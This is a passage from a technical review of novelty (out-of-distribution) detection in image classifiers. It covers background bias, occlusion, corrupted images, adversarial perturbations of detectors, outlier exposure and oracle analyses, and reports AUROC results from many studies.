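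*Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) tests a related situation with CoComageNet, a set of 2,000 photographs that each contain at least two known classes. Detectors could distinguish these photographs from ordinary ImageNet images mainly because the photographs show several known objects. Detection was close to chance on a matching set without multiple labels. A second known object can lower the softmax probability by splitting it between two classes, even when both logits are high, so we can't infer from this result how a novel object would affect detection.

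Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023) address the mixed case in *Building One-class Detector for Anything*. They note that a known object can hide a novel one, as in an image of a dog on a chair. They score each detected object separately and report that this identifies mixed images better than earlier methods do. Their detector uses a model trained on images and text, so the result doesn't show how much a novel object changes the max logit of an ordinary classifier.

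Researchers could test the familiarity hypothesis by pasting novel objects of different sizes into the background of photographs of known objects, leaving the known objects unchanged. If the hypothesis is right, the max logit should barely fall, even when the added object is large and obvious. As a control, they could paste in extra background to separate the effect of the novel object from that of the editing.

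### Familiar backgrounds without the familiar object

A background can also make a novel image look familiar. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a ResNet-18 to separate waterbirds from landbirds. They varied the share of birds shown on the matching background from 50%, where the background was useless as a clue, to 90%, where it was very useful. They then tested the network on pictures of water and land without birds.

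The network classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. The next table shows how many novel images the energy score accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

| Novel images | 50% matching | 70% matching | 90% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and land without birds | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| iSUN scenes | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
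| LSUN scenes | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| House numbers | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

The first row helps separate the hypothesis from the weaker claim. Every column used the same kind of empty scenes, and only the pairing of birds and backgrounds in the training data changed. The extra errors therefore depend on what the network learned to use as evidence, not just on how similar the pictures look. The AUROC for these scenes fell from 0.885 to 0.798, but this drop is uncertain because the results varied a lot over the four training runs, with standard deviations of 0.048 and 0.084.

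The detector accepted 59.9% of the empty scenes even when the background did not predict the type of bird, so part of the difficulty was present before scenery became useful for classification. Detection also got worse for images of house numbers, which have neither birds nor natural backgrounds. This may be because a network that relies on scenery gives less weight to birds, so a missing bird lowers the logits less.

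Ming and colleagues found the same problem with faces. They trained a network to recognise grey hair using photographs in which 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men. It then classified 86.5% of the bald men it was shown as having grey hair. These men lacked the one feature that should have mattered, but their familiar male faces were enough to produce the label.

They also derive why this can happen, using a simplified model with two classes and normally distributed features. Suppose the object's own features favour neither class, and both classes are equally common. The probability of the first class is then

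p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βs))

where *s* is the strength of the background cue and β is half the weight that the classifier gives it. With β = 1, a cue of 1.5 gives a probability of about 0.95, and a cue of 3 gives about 0.998. A strong enough background can therefore produce any level of confidence without help from the object.

Other scores reduce the problem but don't remove it. The next table compares the AUROC for familiar backgrounds or faces with the average for the three unrelated datasets. The bird results use 70% matching backgrounds. The Gram score checks whether features occur together in the usual way.

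| Score | Empty scenery | Unrelated images (birds) | Bald men | Unrelated images (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max softmax | 0.792 | 0.923 | 0.682 | 0.902 |
| Energy | 0.810 | 0.925 | 0.820 | 0.975 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.995 | 0.831 | 0.989 |
| Gram | 0.873 | 0.997 | 0.686 | 0.990 |

The Mahalanobis and Gram scores were nearly perfect on unrelated images but did much worse when familiar features were present, so logit-based scores are not the only ones affected. Ming and colleagues also plotted the features of the bald men and found that they lay between the two known classes and partly overlapped them, which explains why measuring distance helps only somewhat.

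The BackMix paper tested whether breaking the link between object and background would help. Wang and colleagues took 12 known classes and 6 novel ones from COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. They trained one network on the original photographs, one on the objects against plain grey, and one on the objects pasted onto random backgrounds from other images. The table shows the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability in four tests.

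| Training images | Original photographs | Known objects on new backgrounds | All objects on grey | Novel images from iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.672 | 0.590 | 0.647 | 0.749 |
| Objects on grey | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.820 | 0.509 |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 0.695 | 0.836 | 0.810 | 0.856 |

A network trained on the original photographs did worse when known objects appeared in new surroundings, where missing background features can cause false alarms. Training with random backgrounds raised the AUROC in that test from 0.590 to 0.836. But the known test images were cut-and-paste pictures like the training images, while the novel ones were ordinary photographs, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the editing.

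The first column is a fairer comparison because all its test images are unedited. In that column, the AUROC rose by only 0.023, and accuracy on the known classes fell from 80.1% to 76.4%. The novel classes included cats, cows and sheep, and the known classes included dogs and horses, so similar bodies may have caused more of the errors than similar backgrounds. With iNaturalist photographs, which overlap little with the known classes, the AUROC rose by 0.107.

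Wang and colleagues turned this idea into BackMix, a training method that needs no outlines. BackMix estimates which parts of an image the network uses to recognise the object, hides the strongest of them, and pastes a piece of the result into another training image. The second image keeps its label, so the network learns that the pasted material does not indicate the class.

Familiar backgrounds do contribute to missed novelties, but in these tests, removing their influence with BackMix helped much less than its largest reported gains imply. On TinyImageNet, BackMix raised the AUROC of an ordinary softmax classifier from 0.577 to 0.804. But 0.577 is the old baseline from undertrained networks, and Vaze and colleagues' classifier reached 0.830 without BackMix. For CSSR, a stronger method, the increase was from 0.806 to 0.831. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, BackMix raised the softmax result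 from 0.899 to 0.913, while simply blanking out part of each training image gave 0.904.

Objects and backgrounds can also mislead a detector together. In *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning*, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) tested a network trained on COCO with novel images from ImageNet. Some of these images activated several known labels. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to similar animals or to shared sky, grass and sea. Their detector measures evidence both for and against each label. In one example, it correctly flagged an image for which four known labels had both kinds of evidence. A single example doesn't show how often this works, but it illustrates how a detector could use conflicting evidence that can't be seen from the largest logit alone.

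### Familiar parts in the wrong arrangement

An image can also be abnormal even when every part of it is familiar. MVTec LOCO, a dataset of industrial inspection photographs, includes such cases under the label "logical anomalies". One of its products is a box of pushpins in which every compartment should hold exactly one pin. A compartment with two pins is a logical anomaly even if both pins are perfect, whereas a bent pin is a structural anomaly.

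Detectors that compare small patches of an image with patches from normal images tend to do worse on logical anomalies than on structural ones, because each patch of a logical anomaly can look normal by itself. Methods that also model the whole image have narrowed this gap. Both kinds of detector usually learn from normal images without class labels, so their results don't directly test Dietterich and Guyer's claim about the max logit.

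The averaging step described above suggests that a classifier could have the same weakness. If two parts of an image swap places and their features stay the same, the average doesn't change, and neither do the logits. The swap can affect the output only if some of the network's features respond to the arrangement. Real networks have such features, at least for small shapes, which is why shuffling pieces of the images hurt the performance of the ResNet-50 that Burgert and colleagues tested.

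The pushpins could also help distinguish the familiarity hypothesis from the weaker claim that detectors have trouble with small differences. A box with one pin missing and a box with one extra pin both differ from a normal box by a single pin. If small differences are the only problem, a detector should have about equal difficulty with both boxes. If it relies on the absence of familiar features, it should detect the missing pin more easily than the extra one.

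## When do occlusion or deliberate changes mislead the detector?

Hiding enough of a known object makes a max logit detector flag it as novel, and small computed changes to an image's pixels can cause either a false alarm or a missed novelty. Both results fit the familiarity hypothesis, but the pixel changes give it little support because they also defeat detectors that measure distance.

### Hiding a known object

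The half-hidden dog in the invented four-feature network was a false alarm of this kind. The closer an image's original logit is to the threshold, the less covering it takes to cause one. Covering the snout of the fully visible dog lowers its logit from 6 to 3, which is exactly the threshold. A dog in poor light, with activations of 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, has a logit of 4. Covering its snout lowers the logit to 2.5, so the detector flags it.

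Whether the detector raises an alarm also depends on the covering object. A bicycle wheel in front of the first dog's snout might activate the wheel feature at 2, which would lower the dog logit to 2 and trigger the alarm. If a train covers the snout instead and activates the wheel and window features at 3, the train logit is 4.5 and the detector accepts the image.

Dietterich and Guyer tested the prediction with the blurred PASCAL photographs they had made to sort the features. They compared intact novel objects first with intact known objects, then with blurred known objects. The AUROC fell from 0.671 (95% confidence interval 0.642 to 0.700) to 0.540 (0.509 to 0.571).

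Blurring removed about three quarters of the detector's already small advantage over guessing. The AUROC doesn't give the number of false alarms, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that the scores follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 5% of intact known objects would then flag about 12% of blurred ones and about 15% of objects from classes the network had never learned.

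The blur is an extreme stand-in for occlusion. It replaced each pixel of the object with roughly the plain average of a 31-pixel-wide square in a 224-pixel-wide image. It also degraded the whole object and put nothing in front of it, whereas a branch in front of a bird hides some parts completely and leaves others sharp.

Dietterich and Guyer also blurred only the known objects. In the field, leaves and fences cover novel objects too, which can help the detector. In the invented network, covering half the cat's fur and face lowers its logit from 5 to 2.5, so the detector flags the cat as novel. Occlusion of both groups might therefore lower the AUROC less than occlusion of known objects alone, though the false alarms on known objects would remain.

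The earlier feature analysis used the same network and blurred images and already made some fall in the AUROC likely, so the two results are not independent. The test adds an estimate of how much the effect matters for detection.

### Corrupted and restyled photographs

The closest later tests use damaged or restyled images instead of partly covered objects. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected 31,807 photographs from 637 hand-picked classes that are absent from the standard ImageNet training set, and compared these novel images with four kinds of known images. The table gives the AUROC averaged over 13 convolutional networks.

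| Known images | Max softmax | Max logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.798 | 0.805 | 0.648 |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.555 | 0.523 | 0.436 |
| Artistic versions | 0.480 | 0.404 | 0.378 |
| Sketches | 0.464 | 0.410 | 0.307 |

The max logit was barely better than guessing on corrupted photographs and worse than guessing on artistic versions and sketches. It usually rated a known object in an unfamiliar style as more novel than an object from a new class. The Mahalanobis score started lower and also fell below 0.5, the level of guessing, so these false alarms are not limited to scores based on logits.

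Yang and colleagues tested something closer to an everyday change in view by zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 still named the bird with 98% confidence, but the novelty detectors rated the image as less familiar. Before the zoom, the energy score rated it as more familiar than 99% of the novel images. After the zoom, that figure fell to 83.7% for the energy score and 61.4% for ReAct, a method that caps high activations.

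Whether a low score for a damaged image is an error depends on what the detector is for. Yang and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the detector should flag every image that the network misclassifies, whether its class is known or novel. On corrupted photographs, this change raised the max logit's AUROC from 0.523 to 0.769. Many of the apparent false alarms must therefore have been images that the network could no longer classify correctly. The familiarity hypothesis can explain this, since a corruption that removes the features the network uses to recognise a class would both lower the logit and lead to a wrong label. Such alarms are useful in a system that only has to avoid mistakes, but a biologist looking for new species would have to sort through blurry pictures of common ones.

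Another of their experiments shows that missing familiar features cannot be the whole explanation. They applied the scores to five ResNet-50 networks with random weights, which had learned no familiar features. Severely blurred photographs still scored as more novel than clean ones, and noisy photographs as less novel, while images from new classes scored about the same as images from known ones. Some of the effect of blurring in the PASCAL experiment could therefore come from smoothness itself, although trained networks may respond to smoothness differently than random ones. Blurring an equally large patch of background would have shown how much smoothness contributed.

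*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of detection methods, added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ordinary ImageNet test images. The AUROC of most detectors on near-novel classes fell by more than 0.10. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on a ResNet-50 fell from 0.760 to 0.608, while accuracy on the known classes fell from 76.2% to 54.4%.

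Training on varied images recovers some of the loss. With AugMix, which trains on blends of distorted copies of each image, detection performance rose from 0.608 to 0.631 for the softmax score and from 0.612 to 0.697 for SHE, which compares an image's features with stored features from the training classes. A network that learns to recognise a dog despite such distortions is less likely to lose its dog features when the picture is poor.

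### Deliberate changes to the max logit

An adversarial change is a small alteration to an image's pixels, computed to shift a network's output. Dietterich and Guyer expected that hiding a novel object this way would be very easy, since raising one logit is enough. They thought it might also be possible to cause false alarms, but that requires lowering the logit of every class that would otherwise keep the image above the threshold.

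In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) tested both errors on TinyImageNet. They used a VGG32 network trained by Vaze and colleagues and assumed the attacker had full access to its parameters. On unaltered images, the max logit had an AUROC of 0.83.

Which error was easier to cause depended on what the attacker knew. An informed attacker knows which images are novel and alters either only those or only the known ones. When this attacker refined the changes over many steps, altering the novel images cut the AUROC to 0.01 and altering the known images cut it to 0.06. One-step changes cut it to 0.12 and 0.34, respectively, but these two figures are not directly comparable because the changes to the novel images were larger.

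An uninformed attacker makes the same kind of change to every image. Raising familiarity this way lowered the AUROC only slightly, because the scores of known and novel images rose together. Lowering familiarity reduced the AUROC more, because the scores of known images fell more than those of novel images and the two groups became mixed. Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that raising the logits is an effective attack only when the attacker is informed.

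That conclusion holds for the AUROC, but a detector in use has a fixed threshold. The changes raised the median max logit of the novel images above the 99th percentile of the original test scores, so any ordinary threshold would accept at least half of the novel images, however the scores of the known images changed. Someone trying to hide a particular object also knows that it is novel, so the informed case is more relevant to them.

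The changes that lowered familiarity never pushed the median below the 1st percentile of the original scores. This asymmetry fits Dietterich and Guyer's reasoning. If this network's weights are centred on zero like those of the PASCAL network, its largest logit also has a floor at zero but no ceiling. Enevoldsen and colleagues did not check whether this explains their result. They also measured logits rather than individual features, so we don't know whether the changes that raised familiarity imitated a few familiar object parts or added many small contributions. Their experiment covers one network and one dataset.

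They also asked whether such a change affects known and novel images differently, since the effect could then serve as a novelty score. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.81, slightly below the max logit's 0.83. The change had almost the same effect on known and novel images with the same max logit, so measuring the effect seemed to add little. By contrast, *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the scores of known images are more stable than those of novel images, and builds a detector that uses the lowest familiarity score within a small range of changes. It recommends networks trained to resist adversarial changes, which may explain some of the difference in results.

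### Are other scores any safer?

The weakness is common to many kinds of detectors. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) designed their changes to mislead the detectors themselves, and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The known images came from CIFAR-10 and the novel images from eight other datasets. The first three scores in the table use a vision transformer. OpenGAN trains a separate network to tell known images from artificial novel ones, and ATD is a version that Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained to resist such changes.

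| Detector | No changes | Changes to known images | Changes to novel images | Changes to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max softmax | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |
| OpenGAN | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The Mahalanobis score was the best detector on unaltered images but failed completely when the attacker changed both groups. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* likewise reports that small changes flip the decisions of large pretrained networks in both directions, for both distance and softmax scores. All of these scores are smooth functions of the pixels, so an attacker with access to the network can work out which small changes will move them. A feature that responded to novelty itself would be vulnerable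 in the same way.

The scores differ in which error is easier to cause. Changing the novel images did more damage to the softmax score, while changing the known images did more damage to the Mahalanobis score. This also held when CIFAR-100 was the known data. The geometry of the scores may explain the difference. The softmax rates an image as familiar if just one class is well ahead of the others. The Mahalanobis score rates it as novel if its features move away from the class averages, and even a small movement counts heavily in directions where the training images vary little. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not test the max logit, but the softmax pattern matches what Enevoldsen's group found for informed attackers. The familiarity hypothesis may therefore help predict which error is easier to cause, though it doesn't explain why the scores are vulnerable.

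Distance-based detectors can look much safer than logit-based ones when an attacker targets only the classifier. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) altered known images to fool the classifier and tested whether 16 detectors would flag them. Against a strong attack on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the max logit had an AUROC of 0.001 and the Mahalanobis score 0.9995. The attack had raised the logit of a wrong class so far that the altered images looked more familiar than ordinary ones, while their features lay unusually far from every class average. Against a weaker, one-step attack, the max logit did better, with an AUROC of 0.742 compared with 0.529 for the Mahalanobis score. Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate, with partial success only for the two based on Mahalanobis distance.

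*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes a score that detects altered images by checking whether the network's decision stays stable under further small changes. When the attack was designed to keep the decision stable as well as fool the classifier, the score's AUROC fell to 0.09 for small changes and 0.05 for larger ones. But evading the detector weakened the attack, which then fooled the classifier only 6% and 9% of the time. The paper tested only one way of combining the two aims, so stronger attacks might achieve both.

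A defence has to work against changes to both known and novel images. ATOM, an earlier method that trained only on altered novel images, had an AUROC of 0.983 on unaltered CIFAR-10 tests but 0.156 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered the known images. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trains on altered images of both kinds. Its average AUROC was higher than the next best method's by 0.090 against changes to known images, 0.068 against changes to novel images and 0.032 on unaltered images. Like ATD, HALO needs training images from outside the known classes.

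## Can broader training give a network features for things it has never seen?

Broader training gives a network features that respond to many things outside its known classes, and it usually makes novelty detection more accurate. But it doesn't identify which of those features will matter for a novel class the detector has no examples of. A small classifier also lacks some of the features. A model pretrained on web-scale data has most of them, but the problem of selecting the relevant ones remains.

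### The argument that familiarity detection is unavoidable

Dietterich and Guyer conclude that familiarity detection appears to be "an inherent consequence" of learning features from data that lacks the novel classes. Training develops only features that help with the training images, which is why the network did not detect the elephant's trunk.

Dietterich and Guyer suggest that deep networks may detect only the kinds of variation that were present during training, and they compare this with an experiment on kittens. Blakemore and Cooper (1970), in *Development of the brain depends on the visual environment*, raised kittens from the age of two weeks to five months among either vertical or horizontal black-and-white stripes. When the researchers later shook a rod held vertically, the cat raised with vertical stripes played with it and the other cat ignored it. When they held the rod horizontally,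 only the cat raised with horizontal stripes played with it.

Stryker and Sherk (1975) later re-examined the effect in *Modification of cortical orientation selectivity in the cat by restricted visual experience*. According to *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, early recordings from the brains of such animals conflicted, with some showing no cells that responded to the missing orientation and others showing the usual distribution of cells. *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* describes later recordings in which many cells had become unresponsive or unselective. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* notes that optical imaging has since shown that the familiar orientation can take up to twice the area of the perpendicular one.

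Evidence from kittens can't establish how artificial networks behave, but the dispute about the kittens also applies to networks. A network might lack features that respond to a novel object, or it might have them but use them poorly.

### Training on extra classes

If features come from the training classes, more classes should produce more useful features. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-100, with 10 random classes as known, 10 as novel and the other 80 as auxiliary. They trained one DenseNet on the known classes alone and another on the known and auxiliary classes. For both networks, the novelty score was the max logit over the 10 known classes. Auxiliary training raised the average AUROC over five random splits from 0.757 to 0.886.

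The invented four-feature network shows how broader training can help. Its detector missed the cat because fur and a snout were enough to give it a dog logit of 5. Suppose the network must now also recognise rabbits and sheep. Fur no longer sets dogs apart, so its weight for "dog" might fall from 1 to 0.25. A narrower feature for a dog's muzzle, with a weight of 1.75, might replace the snout feature. A dog that activates both features at 3 still has a logit of 0.25 × 3 + 1.75 × 3 = 6. A cat that activates the fur feature at 3 and the muzzle feature at 0.5 now has a logit of only about 1.6. The detector flags it because the network has a stricter test for dogs, even though it has learned nothing about cats.

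Dietterich and Guyer found signs of this specialisation in the real networks. They called a feature active on an image if its activation exceeded the 60th percentile of all activations on known images. With ordinary training, most of the 384 features were active on 30% to 50% of the known test images, and none on fewer than 20%. With auxiliary training, many more features were active on only a few images, including five active on at most 2%. But 20 features were active on at least 70% of the images, and it isn't clear how the classifier used them.

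After auxiliary training, novel images still activated fewer features than known ones, and those features still contributed less to the logits. The average activation on known images rose from 0.34 to 0.51, so the features had become stronger. The Mahalanobis score still reached only 0.588. Auxiliary training therefore made the familiar features more useful for detecting novelty, but it didn't move novel images to a part of the feature space where Mahalanobis distance could reliably separate them from known ones.

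The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variety of classes. The auxiliary network trained on nine times as many classes, which also gave it many more images, and the experiment didn't compare it with a network trained on extra images of the same 10 classes. The novel classes were also related to some of the auxiliary classes. CIFAR-100 consists of 20 groups of five related classes, one of which contains bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. With a random split, on average about three of the four classes related to a novel class will be auxiliary classes. The result is therefore better evidence about novel classes related to the training classes than about objects unlike anything in the training data.

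### Training on examples of the unknown

Outlier exposure also adds training images from outside the known classes, but it ignores their labels. It trains the network to be as uncertain as possible about them:

L = mean over known images of (−log p_y) + α × mean over outliers of (−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ)

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, *K* is the number of known classes and α sets the weight of the outlier term. The outlier term is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/*K*, or 10% with ten known classes.

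Auxiliary training requires the network to tell the extra classes apart, which takes specific features. Outlier exposure requires only the same undecided answer for all outliers, so any features that separate the training outliers from the known classes are enough.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy on known classes by more than 10% when the images were corrupted or came from other collections. Training a network to be unsure about unusual images can evidently make it unsure even when those images show things it should recognise. Wang, Vaze and Han likewise found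 that outlier exposure was the best method on standard benchmarks but performed poorly in larger tests.

Another approach is to give the network an extra output for "unknown". Li and colleagues trained such a network on two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of unknown objects. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra output had learned to detect objects that look like cups and skyscrapers rather than unfamiliar objects in general.

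Both methods can make a detector respond to something present in a novel image, which the ordinary max logit rarely does. But the response depends on how much the image resembles the outliers in the training data, so in effect those outliers have become familiar too.

### What information do the features contain?

A detector may miss a novel object because the features don't distinguish it from known objects, or because the score doesn't use the features that do. Oracle tests distinguish between these two causes. The researcher keeps the encoder fixed, computes the features of known and novel images, and trains a classifier, called the oracle, to tell the two groups apart. If the oracle succeeds on images it hasn't seen, the features contain the necessary information. The oracle needs labelled examples of the novel classes, so it isn't a usable detector.

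Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, applied this test to the ResNet-34 networks trained on 80 CIFAR-100 classes, on which standard outlier detectors had done poorly. The test was also applied to networks trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, with the remaining four as novel. To see how much better the features could be, Garrepalli also trained encoders on the known and novel classes together. Some of the networks were hybrids, trained to reconstruct each image from its features as well as classify it. The table gives the AUROC.

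| Data and training | Max logit | Oracle, encoder trained on known classes | Oracle, encoder trained on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classification only | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10, hybrid | 0.787 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100, classification only | 0.717 | 0.803 | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-100, hybrid | 0.724 | 0.828 | 0.857 |

An encoder trained on only six classes still produced features from which an oracle could detect four other classes with an AUROC of 0.905. Training on all ten classes raised the AUROC to 0.987, so the six-class encoder had lost some information about the novel classes, but the max logit left even more information unused.

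The hybrid networks also learn to reconstruct images, which requires details that a classifier could discard. On CIFAR-10, this raised the oracle's AUROC from 0.905 to 0.983, but the max logit's by only 0.011. The features therefore contained nearly all the information needed to detect the novel classes. Under the familiarity hypothesis, we would expect such a small gain in the max logit because its weights come from the known classes alone.

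On CIFAR-100, the oracle had an AUROC of only 0.857 even when the encoder had trained on the novel classes, so their absence from training can't be the main problem. Garrepalli suggests that with more known classes, a novel class is more likely to share features with one of them. The features may also have been poor in general, since the networks classified only 56% to 58% of known images correctly. This result doesn't contradict the benefit of auxiliary training, because novel images had to differ from 80 known classes here, compared with only 10 in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment.

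The results also depend on the oracle. Garrepalli trained two types, one to separate known from novel images and another to also classify the known ones, and the table shows the better score for each dataset. On the hybrid CIFAR-10 features, one type scored 0.983 and the other 0.851. A high score shows that the features contain the information needed to detect novel images, but a low score may only mean that the oracle failed to extract it.

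*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in other kinds of data. One network learned to classify newsgroup posts without seeing any from a group about Macintosh hardware. Detectors that had no examples of this group had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60. An oracle reached 0.882 using measurements of how the network's output features changed when parts of the network were switched off. Across 19 such comparisons, the oracle scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no ordinary detector closed the gap.

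### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues used oracles to work out why the Mahalanobis score fails on larger networks. They tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with three collections of unfamiliar images. Their analysis splits the score's shortfall from a perfect AUROC into three parts:

1 − A_M = (1 − A_O) + (A_S − A_M) + (A_O − A_S)

A_M is the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis score, A_O is the AUROC of the oracle, and A_S is the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score when it uses only the most helpful directions in feature space. With invented values of A_M = 0.75, A_O = 0.93 and A_S = 0.88, the total shortfall of 0.25 would consist of 0.07 from indistinguishable features, 0.13 from irrelevant features and 0.05 from other causes.

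If a network gives known and novel images the same features, no score based on those features can tell the images apart. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified about 95% of images from these classes correctly, but the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537 when dogs were the novel class. In a two-dimensional plot, the features of dogs almost completely overlapped those of cats. A feature for fur or an animal's face is enough to separate cats from airplanes and trucks, so training did not require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

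This example fits the familiarity hypothesis well, but it doesn't prove that the features contained no difference between cats and dogs. The plot shows only two dimensions, and Li and colleagues don't report an oracle's AUROC for this network. Garrepalli's results with six-class networks suggest that an oracle might have found a difference that the Mahalanobis score missed.

Irrelevant features vary for reasons unrelated to the novelty and obscure the features that would reveal it. To measure their effect, Li and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation in the known and novel images together, using between 32 and 256 of them, whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 0.10 on average. In the vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between that score and the oracle.

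A real detector can't make this selection because it requires the novel images. A developer also can't make it once and reuse it for other kinds of novel images. On the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD (the collection of hand-picked novel classes) made the score much worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist.

A detector can use information that the logits ignore without training on any novel examples. *CORE* (2026) divides the feature vector into a part that affects the logits and a perpendicular part that doesn't. It reports that for known images the perpendicular part points in a direction typical of their class, and that this separates them from unfamiliar images. Adding this evidence to a confidence score gave an average AUROC of 0.849 over five combinations of model and dataset, the highest of the methods compared.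 The method seems to work by checking for a second familiar pattern, so its success doesn't require a feature for anything new.

### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues argue that scores based on logits or probabilities measure how unsure the network is about which known label to choose, not whether the image is novel. An image of known objects can still be hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, and the AUROC for telling these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6. Two familiar objects can split the softmax probability between them, so the false alarms need not come from hidden or missing parts, the cause that Dietterich and Guyer's account would suggest.

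A network can also score novel images as familiar. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and found that it classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it did real trucks. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, all the logit-based scores were close to chance at detecting pictures of striped textures as novel. This may be because stripes are strong evidence for some ImageNet classes, so a picture of stripes alone would still score as familiar.

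Researchers often use ensembles to try to separate novelty from ambiguity. Suppose two networks each give an image a 50% probability of being a cat and a 50% probability of being a dog. Both predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous. If one network is 99% sure of "cat" and the other is 99% sure of "dog", their average is also 50% each, but the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. Researchers hope that networks will disagree about novel images because the training data didn't determine what to predict for them.

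Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as the networks see more data from the known classes, even though novel classes remain just as novel. They fitted a probabilistic final layer on a ResNet-18's features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, its detection of novel classes got worse, until it was close to a single classifier's.

Their experiment varied only the final layer, so all the possible classifiers used the same features. Dietterich and Guyer expected little from such ensembles and argued that the members should have different features. Lang and colleagues' five separately trained networks did, but their disagreement outperformed the max logit only for plants and fungi. Separate encoders may therefore help, but if their training data is similar, they can all miss the same differences.

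### From a thousand classes to web-scale data

Even training on a thousand labelled classes doesn't give a network a consistent response to every concept. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, examined two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They averaged the features of 100 images of each concept, rescaled the average to add up to one, and measured how far individual images departed from it. The rescaling removes differences in overall strength, so the measure depends only on the pattern of activations.

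Images of cats, dogs and cars stayed much closer to their averages than microscope images or photographs of rangoli, a South Asian form of decorative floor art, did. Neither microscopy nor rangoli is an ImageNet class. The networks responded to these unfamiliar images, but assigned them to many unrelated labels rather than representing them as examples of a single concept.

The samples were small, and pictures of rangoli may vary more than pictures of cats. Ponde and colleagues also found that photographs of Turkish roads differed more from the average for Indian roads than other Indian photographs did, so a large difference doesn't necessarily mean a new concept. They didn't test whether any of this would help a detector.

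Models pretrained on far more images detect novel classes better. The table shows the share of novel images that the max logit accepted as known in Li and colleagues' tests, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known ImageNet images. The larger model is the biggest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer whose encoder learned from internet-scale data without labels.

| Novel images | ResNet-50 | Largest DINOv2 model |
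|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 80.4% | 44.8% |
| Textures | 54.4% | 34.4% |

Scale made a large difference, but the better detector still missed almost half of the ImageNet-OOD images. Some of this error comes from the features. With the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues argue that no feature-based detector could remove this error, but their oracle was a linear classifier, which can separate two groups only with a flat boundary. A more flexible classifier might do better, so the 0.05 is an estimate, not a proven minimum.

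The best practical score remained well below the oracle at every size. Using the novel images to select the most useful directions closed much of that gap. For large models, then, most of the remaining problem is finding the right features among those the encoder already has.

Benchmarks can also make large models look better at detecting the unknown than they are. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that detection generally improved with accuracy on ImageNet, but among models above about 75% accuracy, the choice of pretraining data mattered more. Those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, had a much higher AUROC than others with similar accuracy. Like Vaze and colleagues' transformer, these models had already learned about the "novel" classes. Web-scale datasets probably include many of those classes too.

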